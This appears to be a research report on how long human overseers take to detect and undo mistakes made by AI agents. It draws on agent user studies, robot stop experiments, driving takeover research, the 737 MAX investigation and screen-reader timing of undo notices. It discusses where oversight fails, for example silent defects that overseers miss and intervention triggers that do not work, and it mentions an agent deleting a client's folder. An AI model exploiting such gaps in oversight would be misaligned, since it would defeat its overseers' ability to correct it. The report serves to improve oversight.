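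Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded eye movements, heart rate, breathing, typing and cursor movements. The heart and breathing measures didn't separate successes from failures, and the eye measures did so unreliably. Typing was more informative. When participants resolved the defect, they spent 62% of the time not typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% when they missed it. Software that treated keystrokes as a sign of attention could therefore rank more careful overseers below less careful ones.

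A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds up, q depends partly on what the agent has just done, and a more reliable agent would give its overseer longer runs of success during which they could stop looking for defects.

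Feedback may have a more lasting effect. After the first round, participants saw which of their three solutions had failed. They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. The rate of extra checking stayed at about 91%, but more of the checks exposed the defect, and participants interpreted the evidence better. Their confidence barely changed. Practice could explain some of the improvement, since everyone did the rounds in the same order.

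### Checking a finished run

Many overseers give the agent a task, do something else and come back when it has finished. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* examined this practice with Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. The paper's three studies had 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first experiment, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer, six of them because the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them then got the right answer.

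In the second and third studies, participants saw runs that had already finished and judged whether the answer was correct. The second compared three summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to evidence, and a specification that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The third compared Magentic-UI's ordinary log with a new display that linked such a specification to the log.

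| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time per answer | Average confidence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second study: flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 s | Not reported |
| Second study: text with links | 52% | 63% | 390 s | Not reported |
| Second study: specification | 65% | 77% | 525 s | Not reported |
| Third study: ordinary log | 54% | 73% | 233 s | 4.2 |
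| Third study: new display | 54% | 77% | 221 s | 4.6 |

The specification did best in the second study, but each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants were also thinking aloud, which lengthens the times. The third study, which balanced the tasks across displays, had less encouraging results. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. Overall accuracy rose slightly, entirely because participants flagged fewer correct answers as wrong.

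Participants who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 seconds with the ordinary log, but that difference is uncertain enough that the new display may not have made them faster. Among those who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence was 4.8 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary log.

Participants who missed an error with the ordinary log spent 252 seconds looking, almost as long as those who caught one. In the second study, participants made many of their mistaken judgements because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrong step can be hard to spot in a list that otherwise looks sensible, and spending more time on the same list may not help.

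These times mainly measure how long participants took to understand what had happened. The clock started when a participant opened a finished run, so the times exclude how long a real user would have been away. The third study also had a soft limit of five minutes, with a timer that turned red. This probably shortened the longest times, which matter most when choosing a window long enough for 90% of overseers.

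### When to interrupt

Someone who sees an agent struggling still has to decide whether to stop it. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) tested whether people agree on when to intervene. Three trained annotators independently read the log of a coding agent that took 56 actions to fix a bug. They marked each action at which the agent should have paused, reconsidered its approach or clarified something. They were told that interventions should be the exception.

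The three annotators marked 8, 6 and 15 of the 56 actions. Of the 23 different actions they marked, 17 were marked by only one annotator and none by all three. Their agreement on where to intervene was 0.047, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A common minimum for tentative conclusions is 0.667. Modgil had discarded one annotator's first attempt, which marked 53 actions, and asked for another with clearer instructions.

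This was a single run with three annotators, and the agent eventually fixed the bug without help, so it is unclear whether anyone needed to intervene. People would probably agree more about a deleted client folder. The annotators also read at their own pace, so the results concern the decision to interrupt, not how quickly people make it. However, they show that it is difficult to measure reaction time from when a person "should have" intervened, because judges may disagree about that moment, whereas the log records the time of a wrong deletion.

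Modgil also tested whether software could decide when an agent should call its overseer, so that it would do so only when necessary. One kind of trigger kept a running score of how frustrated a human developer would be in the agent's place and fired above a threshold. A second combined this score with patterns such as repeated failures, a third looked for telltale words in the agent's reasoning, and a fourth used a language model to judge each action. None matched the annotators well, but the annotators also disagreed with each other, which limits how closely any trigger could match them.

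The threshold triggers fired on 39% to 83% of all actions across five runs. Modgil first thought this happened because the agents never seemed to recover from their difficulties, but later withdrew that explanation. The software could not register a recovery, and the part meant to lower the score over time never ran. The reported firing rates are still correct, but because the software was faulty, they provide little evidence about agents.

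Among the language models, GPT-5.4 mini never recommended an intervention. GPT-5.4, when it could see the whole run so far, recommended a pause at 14% of actions and reconsideration at 32%. Claude recommended reconsideration 6 times in one run and 13 times in another under identical settings. An overseer would get no help from GPT-5.4 mini's silence, and would soon ignore a trigger that fires at a third of all actions.

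### How long stepping in takes

The shortest times come from an experiment with a physical robot. In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) asked 33 people to tell a robot to put an object on a plate and to say "stop" if it made a mistake. A language model controlled the robot, and the researchers set it up to fail in two trials out of three, either by picking up the wrong object or by putting the right one on the wrong plate. A screen on the robot's head showed a pair of eyes that turned towards whatever the robot was attending to. In half the trials, the eyes also showed a reflection of that object or plate.

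| Error | Average time to "stop", ordinary eyes | Average time to "stop", mirror eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 5.5 s | 4.7 s |
| Wrong plate | 15.8 s | 14.6 s |

The 15 seconds people took to react to the wrong plate include time before the error was visible. The clock started at function onset, when the robot began to execute the command, and the robot reached for the object before it went near a plate. Most of the ten-second difference between the rows is therefore time the robot spent moving. Calculating a reaction time would require subtracting the time at which the error became visible.

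That moment is hard to define. With mirror eyes, the robot looked at the wrong plate well before its arm moved there, and a few people stopped it about ten seconds earlier than anyone did with ordinary eyes. According to Krüger and colleagues, most participants seemed to notice the look but waited for the arm to confirm it. Waiting was reasonable because a robot may look at a plate for many reasons, but it left them less time to prevent the error. The researchers observed this hesitation but did not measure it.

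Conditions were close to ideal, since participants stood in front of the robot with nothing else to do, expected mistakes and only had to say one word. Even so, when the robot had ordinary eyes, they took 2.5 to 12.7 seconds to stop it from taking the wrong object. Saying "stop" made the robot put down whatever it was holding and halt, which doesn't necessarily return everything to its place. A blind overseer would need the warning in some form other than a reflection.

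In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) came closest to timing people's corrections of a software agent. They first watched eight people use commercial agents. The participants commonly checked the final result, went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest. In 5 of 40 trials, they missed an error.

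In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error. In three of those six, the interface prompted a check only at the end, while in the other three it also prompted checks at intermediate points.

An average task took 247 seconds, and the agent was working for about 196 of them. Participants spent around 32 seconds checking whether the work was right and 22 seconds finding the faulty step. They could then click to mark that step as wrong, and the agent redid everything from there, but a real user would often have to explain what to do differently.

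A model of expected time determined where the intermediate checks went. If each step succeeds with probability p, the first error falls at step m with probability p^(m−1) × (1 − p). If the person discovers it at a check after step j, they inspect steps 1 to m and correct the error, and the agent redoes steps m to j. Adding checks takes time even when every step succeeds, but it reduces the work to redo after an error.

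The shopping task had eight steps, each with an assumed success rate of 87.5%, so the chance of a run without errors was 0.875^8, or 34%. The agent took 20 seconds per step. An error in the first step therefore meant repeating 160 seconds of work if the person found it at the end, and 40 seconds if they found it after step 2.

Intermediate checks reduced the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. In a survey afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants preferred the checks.

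The model minimises time on the assumption that the agent can redo any step. At a success rate of 99% per step, an eight-step run would finish without an error 92% of the time, and the same calculation would give fewer checks. That is fine when the agent is filling a shopping cart, but if one step deletes a folder and the bin empties before the next check, the time saved doesn't make up for the lost files. Zhou and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions.

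*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports even shorter times for CowPilot, a web agent that people can pause or overrule. In set tasks, participants spent an average of 23.9 seconds intervening and the agent worked for 93.1 seconds. In free-form tasks, the averages were 13.8 and 71.7 seconds. None of these figures measures how long people took to notice that they needed to intervene. On average, participants were neutral about whether the agent had helped them finish faster.

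### What the clocks leave out

The times range from a few seconds to more than ten minutes, largely because the researchers were timing different things.

| Study | What the time covers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Krüger and colleagues | From the start of the robot's action to the word "stop" | 4.7 to 15.8 s |
| *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* | The person's interventions during a task | 13.8 to 23.9 s |
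| Zhou and colleagues | Checking the work when asked and finding the faulty step | About 54 s |
| *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, third study | From opening a finished run to a verdict | 221 to 233 s |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A whole programming task in which the person resolved a silent defect | 10.8 min |

Adding these rows would not give a correction time, because the stages overlap, the tasks have little in common, and the later rows include work unrelated to an error.

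All of these people also expected to supervise, and errors were common. Half of the answers in the third Magentic-UI study were wrong, the robot made errors in two thirds of its trials, and the simulated agent made errors in six sevenths. An overseer whose agent fails once a month has less reason to check its work. The drop from 12 of 24 to 1 of 11 after a single correct task, if it is real, suggests that q could be much higher in ordinary use than in these experiments.

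The largest omission in these experiments is the time before the person starts looking. Research on automated driving often measures the time from an alert to the driver's response, but an agent's mistake often comes with no alert. The design firm's owner needed 15 minutes to read the log, decide and find the bin, and most of these experiments measure something comparable to those 15 minutes. They would have started measuring on Monday morning, more than 36 hours after the bin had emptied.

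## Reaction times measured in driving, aviation and vigilance research

Psychologists and engineers have timed thousands of people, most of them drivers, who had to step in when automation failed. Their experiments usually begin with an alert, so they measure how quickly people act on one. Few experiments with software agents have measured this. Aviation accidents show what can happen when several alerts arrive at once, and vigilance research covers people who must spot rare errors without an alert.

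### How quickly drivers take over

Some automated cars let the driver read or watch a film, but ask them to take over when the car meets something it can't handle. Takeover time runs from that request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compiled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants, and the mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds. A group that had to brake when a red stop sign appeared averaged 0.87 seconds, while a group that got a 60-second countdown averaged 19.8 seconds.

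Many of the studies compared two conditions within the same experiment, which gives a better idea of what causes the differences.

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget instead of a shorter one | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Reading or watching something hands-free | 0.29 s slower |
| An alert instead of no alert | 0.58 s faster |
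| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 s faster |
| A sound or vibration instead of a purely visual alert | 1.41 s faster |

The last row is based on five or fewer studies. It still makes sense, because a driver looking at a screen can miss a dashboard symbol but will usually hear a chime.

The time budget is the time between the alert and the moment the car reaches the obstacle or the limit of what it can handle. Drivers with a larger time budget take longer to respond. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between how fast people can respond and how fast they see a reason to. With time to spare, drivers check their mirrors or adjust their seat before they touch the controls.

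If overseers of agents behave the same way, correction time depends partly on the correction window. People may read the log first if they know they have five minutes, but click at once if they see a 30-second countdown. A designer who used correction times measured with a five-minute window to predict responses in a 30-second one would then underestimate how many people respond in time, and might overestimate how many choose correctly.

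Age had no consistent effect, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older drivers may compensate by responding promptly when they don't need to, or by getting less absorbed in other tasks. In *Highly automated driving*, a study of individual abilities, working memory was the main predictor of whether a takeover succeeded. An agent is unlikely to know much about its user's working memory, even if it knows their age.

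### The slow end of the range

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton objected to designing for the average driver. They put 26 people aged 20 to 52 in a simulator at 70 miles per hour and asked them to take over from the automation when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At that speed, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. The slowest drivers may have taken longer than they needed to, so the range doesn't show how slow they would be in an emergency.

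*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that the field still mostly reports averages. The meta-analysis gives some indication of the spread, because in the 14 studies that reported both the mean and the median, the mean was 12.3% higher. If takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, that ratio implies a sigma of about 0.48, and a window long enough for 90% of the drivers who respond would be about 1.9 times the median. The illustrative overseers with a sigma of 1 needed a window 3.6 times the median.

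That narrower spread would be a poor assumption for overseers of agents, because every driver in an experiment sits in the same seat and gets the same alert, whereas one overseer may be at the screen and another asleep. The studies also left out drivers who never responded, so if 95 drivers average 2.7 seconds and five do nothing, the published mean is 2.7 seconds. Those five are the most likely to crash. They belong in q, the probability of never noticing, or in a separate term for people who notice but don't act. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who is asleep, and that their averages can't establish a safe time budget.

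Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) summarises four manufacturers' records of 1,143 takeovers, with an average time of 1.14 seconds. That is less than half the average in the meta-analysis, so simulator times don't translate directly to the road. But the manufacturers' records may largely describe people who were watching for trouble, so they don't show that ordinary drivers are faster than the simulator results suggest.

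### Why a fast response is not a correction

A driver can easily put a hand on the wheel without knowing what is happening on the road. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2016) tested this in *Is take-over time all that matters?* with 79 people in a driving simulator. While the car drove itself, some wrote an email, read a news text or watched a video, and a control group had no other task. Each person then had to take over in four non-critical situations.

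The distracted drivers put their hands back on the wheel as quickly as the control group and began to steer or brake at about the same time. But those who had been reading or watching a video then strayed an average of 8 to 9 centimetres further from the centre of the lane. That deviation is too small to cause a crash in most lanes, but it shows that two groups with nearly identical takeover times can differ in how well they drive afterwards. Zeeb and colleagues suggest that people get ready to move almost by reflex, while distraction impairs their understanding of the situation.

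Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, timed each step of the takeover separately. Their 60 participants were aged 20 to 76, and the most distracted group played Tetris on a tablet until the car signalled them to take over.

| What the driver did | Time by which 90% of the most distracted drivers had done it |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 s |
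| Had hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 s |
| Looked at the mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 s |

Many of these drivers were probably in control of the car for several seconds before they knew what was behind them or how fast they were going. Mirror glances are an imperfect sign of understanding, since people can look without taking anything in. Still, a designer who measured only the time until the automation was off would have recorded 8 seconds and missed much of what makes a takeover safe.

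A longer warning can lead to a slower but better response. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds of warning, but their reactions were safest and least demanding with seven.

Liang and colleagues build this difference into their definition of a sufficient time budget, after reviewing 100 articles:

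Time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

Takeover time ends with the driver's first deliberate input, commonly defined as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake by more than 10%. The buffer is extra time for bringing the car under proper control and for errors in predicting takeover time. Liang and colleagues calculated the buffer by subtracting takeover times from the time budgets that earlier studies had recommended. The average buffer was 6.00 seconds and the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, so more than two thirds of the average recommended budget came after the driver's first input. These buffers are recommended margins, not measured recovery times. However, one of the studies tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that drivers needed at least 4 seconds to keep collisions below a preset rate.

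Liang and colleagues also argue that a budget can be too long. If a car's request for help comes long before anything appears on the road, the driver may take it for a false alarm. They therefore expect results to improve as the budget grows, peak, and then decline slowly. They based this curve on a qualitative reading of the literature and propose experiments to test it.

The software equivalent of grabbing the wheel is pressing "Restore" as soon as an alert appears. An overseer who does that within five seconds may restore the wrong version or erase a colleague's later edits, as happened when Waghmare and Sufi restored whole files. If repairing the result then takes ten minutes, those ten minutes count towards correction time.

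### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft manufacturers make assumptions about how people will respond before anyone flies the plane. Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS, a new function on the 737 MAX, activated by mistake. MCAS could automatically push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS would push again five seconds later.

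According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, take "immediate action" to relieve the forces on the controls, and follow the emergency procedure they had memorised. The report doesn't define "immediate" in seconds. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Based on them, Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

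Boeing had pilots try the failure in a simulator, but the test moved the stabiliser directly and did not simulate a faulty sensor. The pilots felt the extra force on the controls and could see the trim wheel turning. In the real failures, the bad sensor reading also set off warnings that the test did not include: the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

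Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. On the Lion Air flight in October 2018, MCAS, an automated flight-control function, pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. The crew countered every push, though not fully towards the end. Each response dealt only with the latest movement and left MCAS active.

On the Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, MCAS first moved the stabiliser for nine seconds, and the captain began to counter it about three seconds after it stopped. After MCAS moved the stabiliser a second time, the crew discussed the switches that cut power to its motor, and the flight data indicate that they used them. This stopped MCAS, but the stabiliser was still in the wrong position, so the pilots had to keep pulling back on the controls to stay level. The data suggest that the switches were no longer in the cut-out position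 about half a minute before the crash. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

The crew of the Lion Air plane's previous flight had survived the same fault. The captain used the cut-out switches, put them back to normal, saw the problem return and cut the power again. The crew then adjusted the stabiliser manually for the rest of the flight. This remedy worked, but trained pilots differed in whether and when they found it. The three flights show that Boeing was wrong to assume a single response, though they are too few to give a distribution of response times.

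The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect the pilots' responses. Research it cites suggests that competing alerts can overload people and narrow their attention, so they respond late or deal with the wrong problem first. French investigators had similarly concluded that a succession of failure messages did not help the crew of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009, to diagnose the blocked airspeed sensors or find the right procedure.

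The board made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reconsider its assumptions about how pilots would respond to a failure, taking into account every alert the failure could produce, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might respond differently. It wanted makers of other airliners to do the same, and the FAA to tell regulators abroad. The board also asked for tested methods of checking assumptions about pilots, and for rules requiring manufacturers to use them. Finally, it recommended standards for diagnostic tools that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and a requirement to install such tools.

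A test of an agent's undo feature could easily repeat Boeing's mistake. A designer might show people one message, "The agent deleted a folder", and time how long they take to restore the folder. A real deletion might also break a website, trigger error emails and prompt a colleague to ask why a link has stopped working. An overseer might spend half an hour repairing the website before noticing the deletion. Like the switches on the Ethiopian flight, a "Stop" button prevents the agent's next action but leaves its earlier changes in place.

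### Watching for rare errors

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how long radar operators on aircraft could usefully watch a screen. In his seemingly very easy task, as Shalev describes it in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, people watched a six-inch pointer on a clock-like device and reported rare irregularities in its movement. They detected fewer irregularities as time went on, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A later computerised version of the test, given to 25 undergraduates, produced results equivalent to Mackworth's.

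A lower detection rate can have several causes. People may become worse at telling an error from normal activity, or they may want stronger evidence before they report one. Their attention may also lapse, so they miss even an obvious signal. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) argue that many vigilance tasks can't separate these causes well, partly because they produce very few false alarms to analyse.

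Signal detection theory shows how the second cause works. Suppose an overseer gives each of an agent's steps a mental score for how wrong it looks. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for correct steps and 2 for errors. An overseer who reports everything above 1 catches 84% of errors and wrongly flags 16% of correct steps. If the threshold rises to 2, the overseer catches only 50% of errors, although the errors look as suspicious as before.

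People miss more the longer they keep watching. This decrement is well established, and the evidence favours more than one cause. A commentary, *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, reanalysed data from 553 people and attributed the decrement to shifting response thresholds and more frequent lapses. *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (2019) repeated an earlier online experiment in which people watched for words with a certain meaning. The earlier result held up with corrected measures of signal detection but not with the traditional ones, so claims about the cause can depend on how researchers analyse the data.

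These causes need different remedies. An overseer who demands too much evidence may do better if reminded of the consequences of missing an error. An overseer whose attention has lapsed needs an interruption, because they won't benefit from a clearer log if they aren't reading it.

Rarity alone can also raise the threshold. If p is the share of steps that are wrong and d is the average difference in score between errors and correct steps, an overseer who wants to make as few mistaken judgements as possible should use

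threshold = d/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d

With d = 2, as in the example above, the results are:

| Share of steps that are wrong | Errors caught | Correct steps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 2% |
| 1% | 10% | Under 0.1% |

This overseer misses errors even when alert and careful. When only one step in a hundred is wrong, most suspicious-looking steps are fine, and letting them pass gives the fewest mistaken judgements. But this calculation gives a missed error and a needless check equal weight. If a missed error is 99 times as bad, the best threshold at a 1% error rate falls back to 1. The overseer then catches 84% of errors again, but makes about 19 needless checks for every error caught, which few people would keep up for long.

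When people oversee agents, the rarity of errors probably matters more than hours of continuous watching, because people seldom watch an agent for long at a stretch but may go weeks without seeing a serious error. A rising threshold could also explain why participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment caught fewer silent defects after a correct task than after a visible failure, but the group was so small that the difference could also be due to chance.

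### What carries over to software agents

The driving results apply best to an overseer who is at the screen and gets a clear alert. That person can probably begin to respond within a few seconds. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, checking the work and finding the faulty step took about 54 seconds, so reacting a second sooner would hardly change the total. A sound alert could still help considerably if it reaches people who would have missed a visual one.

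Drivers also have advantages that many overseers lack. They are in the car, while the design firm's owner was away for 60 hours. Kuehn and colleagues' participants had held a licence for 18 years on average and practised with the system before the experiment. The simulated car detected every situation it couldn't handle and never gave a false alarm, whereas software agents often fail without an alert.

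Even without an alert, a driver can often see that something is wrong. In many of the studies that Zhang and colleagues counted as having no takeover request, a critical event on the road was the signal. Studies such as *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* are closer to the case of an agent that fails silently, because the automation stops working without an alert. But a driver who looks up can see the car leaving its lane, whereas the owner of a storage drive may have no reason to look for a missing folder.

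In other ways, software agents are easier to supervise. At 120 kilometres per hour, a car travels 267 metres in the eight seconds that Kuehn and colleagues consider the minimum for 90% of drivers to react correctly. But a software agent can often wait without causing harm, and its overseer may have days to undo an action.

Kuehn and colleagues recommend that a car keep driving itself until the driver has clearly shown they are ready. In their simulator, the car stopped if nobody took over within ten seconds, as happened with some drivers. An agent could likewise pause before its next deletion if nobody answers an alert, though the correction window for earlier deletions would keep running.

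## Accessibility standards and how a screen reader delivers an undo notice

Notices on web pages don't reach every user at the same moment, as alerts do in most driving experiments. A sighted user may see a notice within a second, but a blind user hears it only if the page's code passes it to their screen reader, and someone using a magnifier may be looking at another part of the screen. Many of these notices are toasts, small messages that disappear by themselves. Gmail shows one after a user sends an email, with the words "Message sent" and an Undo option. Google introduced Undo Send as an experiment in 2009 and made it official in 2015, according to Kokalitcheva (2015), in *Gmail now officially lets you ‘Undo Send’ those really embarrassing e-mails*.

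The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are the main international rules for making web pages usable by disabled people. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, publishes them at three levels, of which A is the most basic and AA the next. Several of the rules affect undo notices, and following one notice through a screen reader makes the reasons for them easier to see.

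### From the page to the listener

A screen reader reads from one place in the page at a time, and it stays there when a toast appears somewhere else. According to Vispero, which makes the JAWS screen reader, developers typically put the toast's code at the end of the page so that the toast displays on top of everything else. A blind user in the middle of a list of emails would not normally come across it there, so the page's code has to make the screen reader announce it.

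To have a screen reader announce an undo notice, the developer marks part of the page as a live region, which makes the screen reader announce changes to its text. If the page creates the region and fills it at the same moment, the user may hear nothing. Vispero's sample code creates an empty region and waits 250 milliseconds before adding the text. Because the screen reader only announces text that changes, it won't announce a second "Message sent" that simply replaces the first. Material Design's *Snackbars*, part of an older version of Google's design guidelines, describes a workaround that clears the text and then restores it, but this did not support VoiceOver on Mac computers. Scott O'Hara, an accessibility specialist, warns that while an open dialog box blocks the rest of the page, a screen reader may not announce a toast that belongs to the page behind it, and nobody can use the toast's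 buttons.

The announcement then joins a queue. According to documentation from the software company Appfire, a polite live region waits for a suitable pause, such as the end of the current sentence, and leaves earlier messages in the queue. A polite notice may therefore come too late if the user has only a few seconds to act. An assertive notice interrupts the current speech immediately, but it could be cut off by the next one. Design systems, which are collections of ready-made interface parts, differ on which to use. Red Hat's *Alert* makes toasts polite, while in Microsoft's *Toast* every type except plain information is assertive.

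A screen reader speaks the undo notice in about a second. A user who is talking to a colleague may miss it, and once the notice disappears, they can't reread it unless the program keeps a history of its notices.

### Looking for the button

Screen readers read the text in a live region without identifying buttons or links. In O'Hara's example, the user hears "Your message was sent. Undo" and has to guess whether "Undo" is a button or a link. Screen readers have separate commands for jumping to the next button and the next link, so a user who guesses wrong searches for the wrong type of element.

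Users can also get there by pressing Tab repeatedly, which moves through everything on the page that responds to the keyboard. Vispero gives an example of a page where a toast's Close button is 29 Tab stops away. It concludes that keyboard users would never reach such a button within five seconds and that most mouse users would struggle too.

Radix, a library of interface components, pauses a toast's timer when the mouse is over the toast, when the keyboard focus is inside it, or when the user switches to another window. But many blind people explore a page with a virtual cursor, a reading position separate from the mouse and the keyboard focus. In some screen readers, according to O'Hara, moving this cursor onto a toast doesn't pause the timer, so the Undo button can vanish just as the user finds it. A user who presses it in time may still lose their place and have to start again from the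 top of the page, unless the developer has written code to send them somewhere sensible.

### A timing for a mouse and a screen reader

Neither Vispero nor O'Hara timed real users, so the figures below are estimates. Suppose that several people each send an email and realise, as soon as the notice reaches them, that it went to the wrong person. The assumptions are:

- One person reads the notice and uses a mouse. Another listens at the same speed, 200 words a minute, or 0.3 seconds a word. Sainsbury's, the British supermarket chain, gives this as the average reading speed in its design guidelines, although it wrongly converts it to 30 milliseconds a word. A third, more practised listener uses 400 words a minute.
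- When the notice arrives, the screen reader still has ten words to read about the page that has just reopened.
- The Undo button is 29 Tab presses away, as in Vispero's illustration. Each press takes 0.2 seconds, plus the time to hear two words and reject the item.
- Deciding takes everyone one second. The mouse user needs one second to notice the toast and 1.1 seconds to click on it, while the listeners need half a second to press the button once they find it.

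| Step | Mouse user | Listener, 200 words a minute | Listener, 400 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live region becomes ready | – | 0.25 s | 0.25 s |
| Earlier speech finishes | – | 3.0 s | 1.5 s |
| Noticing the toast | 1.0 s | – | – |
| Reading or hearing three words | 0.9 s | 0.9 s | 0.45 s |
| Deciding | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Reaching and pressing Undo | 1.1 s | 23.7 s | 15.0 s |
| **Total** | **4.0 s** | **28.9 s** | **18.2 s** |

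Most of the difference comes from the search. An assertive announcement would save the slower listener the three seconds in the queue, leaving nearly 26 seconds. An experienced user who knows that toasts tend to be at the end of the page could jump there and step back, perhaps in three key presses. Radix offers a keyboard shortcut that goes straight to its toasts.

| Route to the button | 200 words a minute | 400 words a minute |
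|---|---|---|
| 29 Tab presses | 28.9 s | 18.2 s |
| End of the page, then back (3 presses) | 8.1 s | 5.2 s |
| Shortcut to the toast (1 press) | 6.5 s | 4.2 s |

A practised screen reader user who uses the shortcut is almost as fast as a mouse user, so blindness itself accounts for little of the delay. But the shortcut helps only people who know about it.

These are typical times. If they vary as much as drivers' takeover times seem to, a 90% chance of success requires nearly twice as long, or about 7 seconds for the mouse user, 34 for the faster listener with 29 stops to cross, and 53 for the slower one. These figures exclude anyone who never hears the notice.

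Each of the three people had also written the email themselves. If an agent had sent it, they would have to find out what it said before they could object. Reading 100 words at 200 words a minute takes 30 seconds.

### How long the notices last

Gmail's default cancellation period is five seconds (Levine, 2023, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*). If the toast works as assumed above, the mouse user finishes with a second to spare. The faster listener needs the 20-second setting and the slower one needs the 30-second setting, each with less than two seconds to spare. Even the 30-second setting would not give either listener a 90% chance of finishing in time.

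Toasts in the major design systems mostly last five to ten seconds. Radix uses five seconds by default, as did Material Design's older web version, which allowed four to ten. Microsoft's last seven seconds when they have no button, and Red Hat's timed toasts last about eight. Shopify's now-unsupported *Toast* component requires at least ten seconds for a toast with a button, and allows the button only if the same action is available elsewhere on the page. All of these durations are well short of 18 seconds.

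Some designers calculate the duration from the length of the text. Kutluoglu (2017) described using three seconds plus 60 milliseconds per character, but preferred to avoid toasts altogether. "Message sent. Undo" has 18 characters, so it would stay for 4.1 seconds, almost exactly as long as the mouse user needs. The formula allows time for reading, but a blind user in this example spends most of the time getting to the button, and how long that takes depends on the rest of the page.

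Several systems no longer put a time limit on toasts with buttons. Adobe's do not vanish by themselves. Flutter's *SnackBar with action no longer auto-dismisses* describes the same behaviour as a new default in Google's app-building toolkit. Flutter previously made this exception only when a screen reader was running. Extending it to everyone also helps people whom software can't easily identify, such as slow readers. According to Kotlin's *Snackbar*, the documentation for a similar Android component, such messages should stay until the user performs another action. Moving the keyboard focus doesn't count as an action. Otherwise, a person could dismiss the message by trying to reach it.

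A toast that stays on screen is no use once the program can no longer undo the action. An email program could show the undo button all afternoon but send the message after five seconds. The correction window is therefore the shorter of how long the control remains available and how long the program can still reverse the action. A designer who keeps the control available for longer has to extend the reversal period as well.

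### The rule on time limits

WCAG rule 2.2.1, at level A, covers time limits that a web page sets. The page must meet at least one of three conditions, which W3C's *Understanding SC 2.2.1 Timing Adjustable (Level A)* lists from most to least helpful:

- The user can turn off the limit before encountering it.
- The user can adjust the limit beforehand, up to at least ten times the default.
- The page warns the user before time runs out and gives them at least 20 seconds to extend the limit with a simple action, such as pressing the space bar. It must let them do this at least ten times.

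The rule exempts time limits that are a required part of a real-time event such as an auction, limits that can't be extended without defeating the purpose of the activity, and limits longer than 20 hours.

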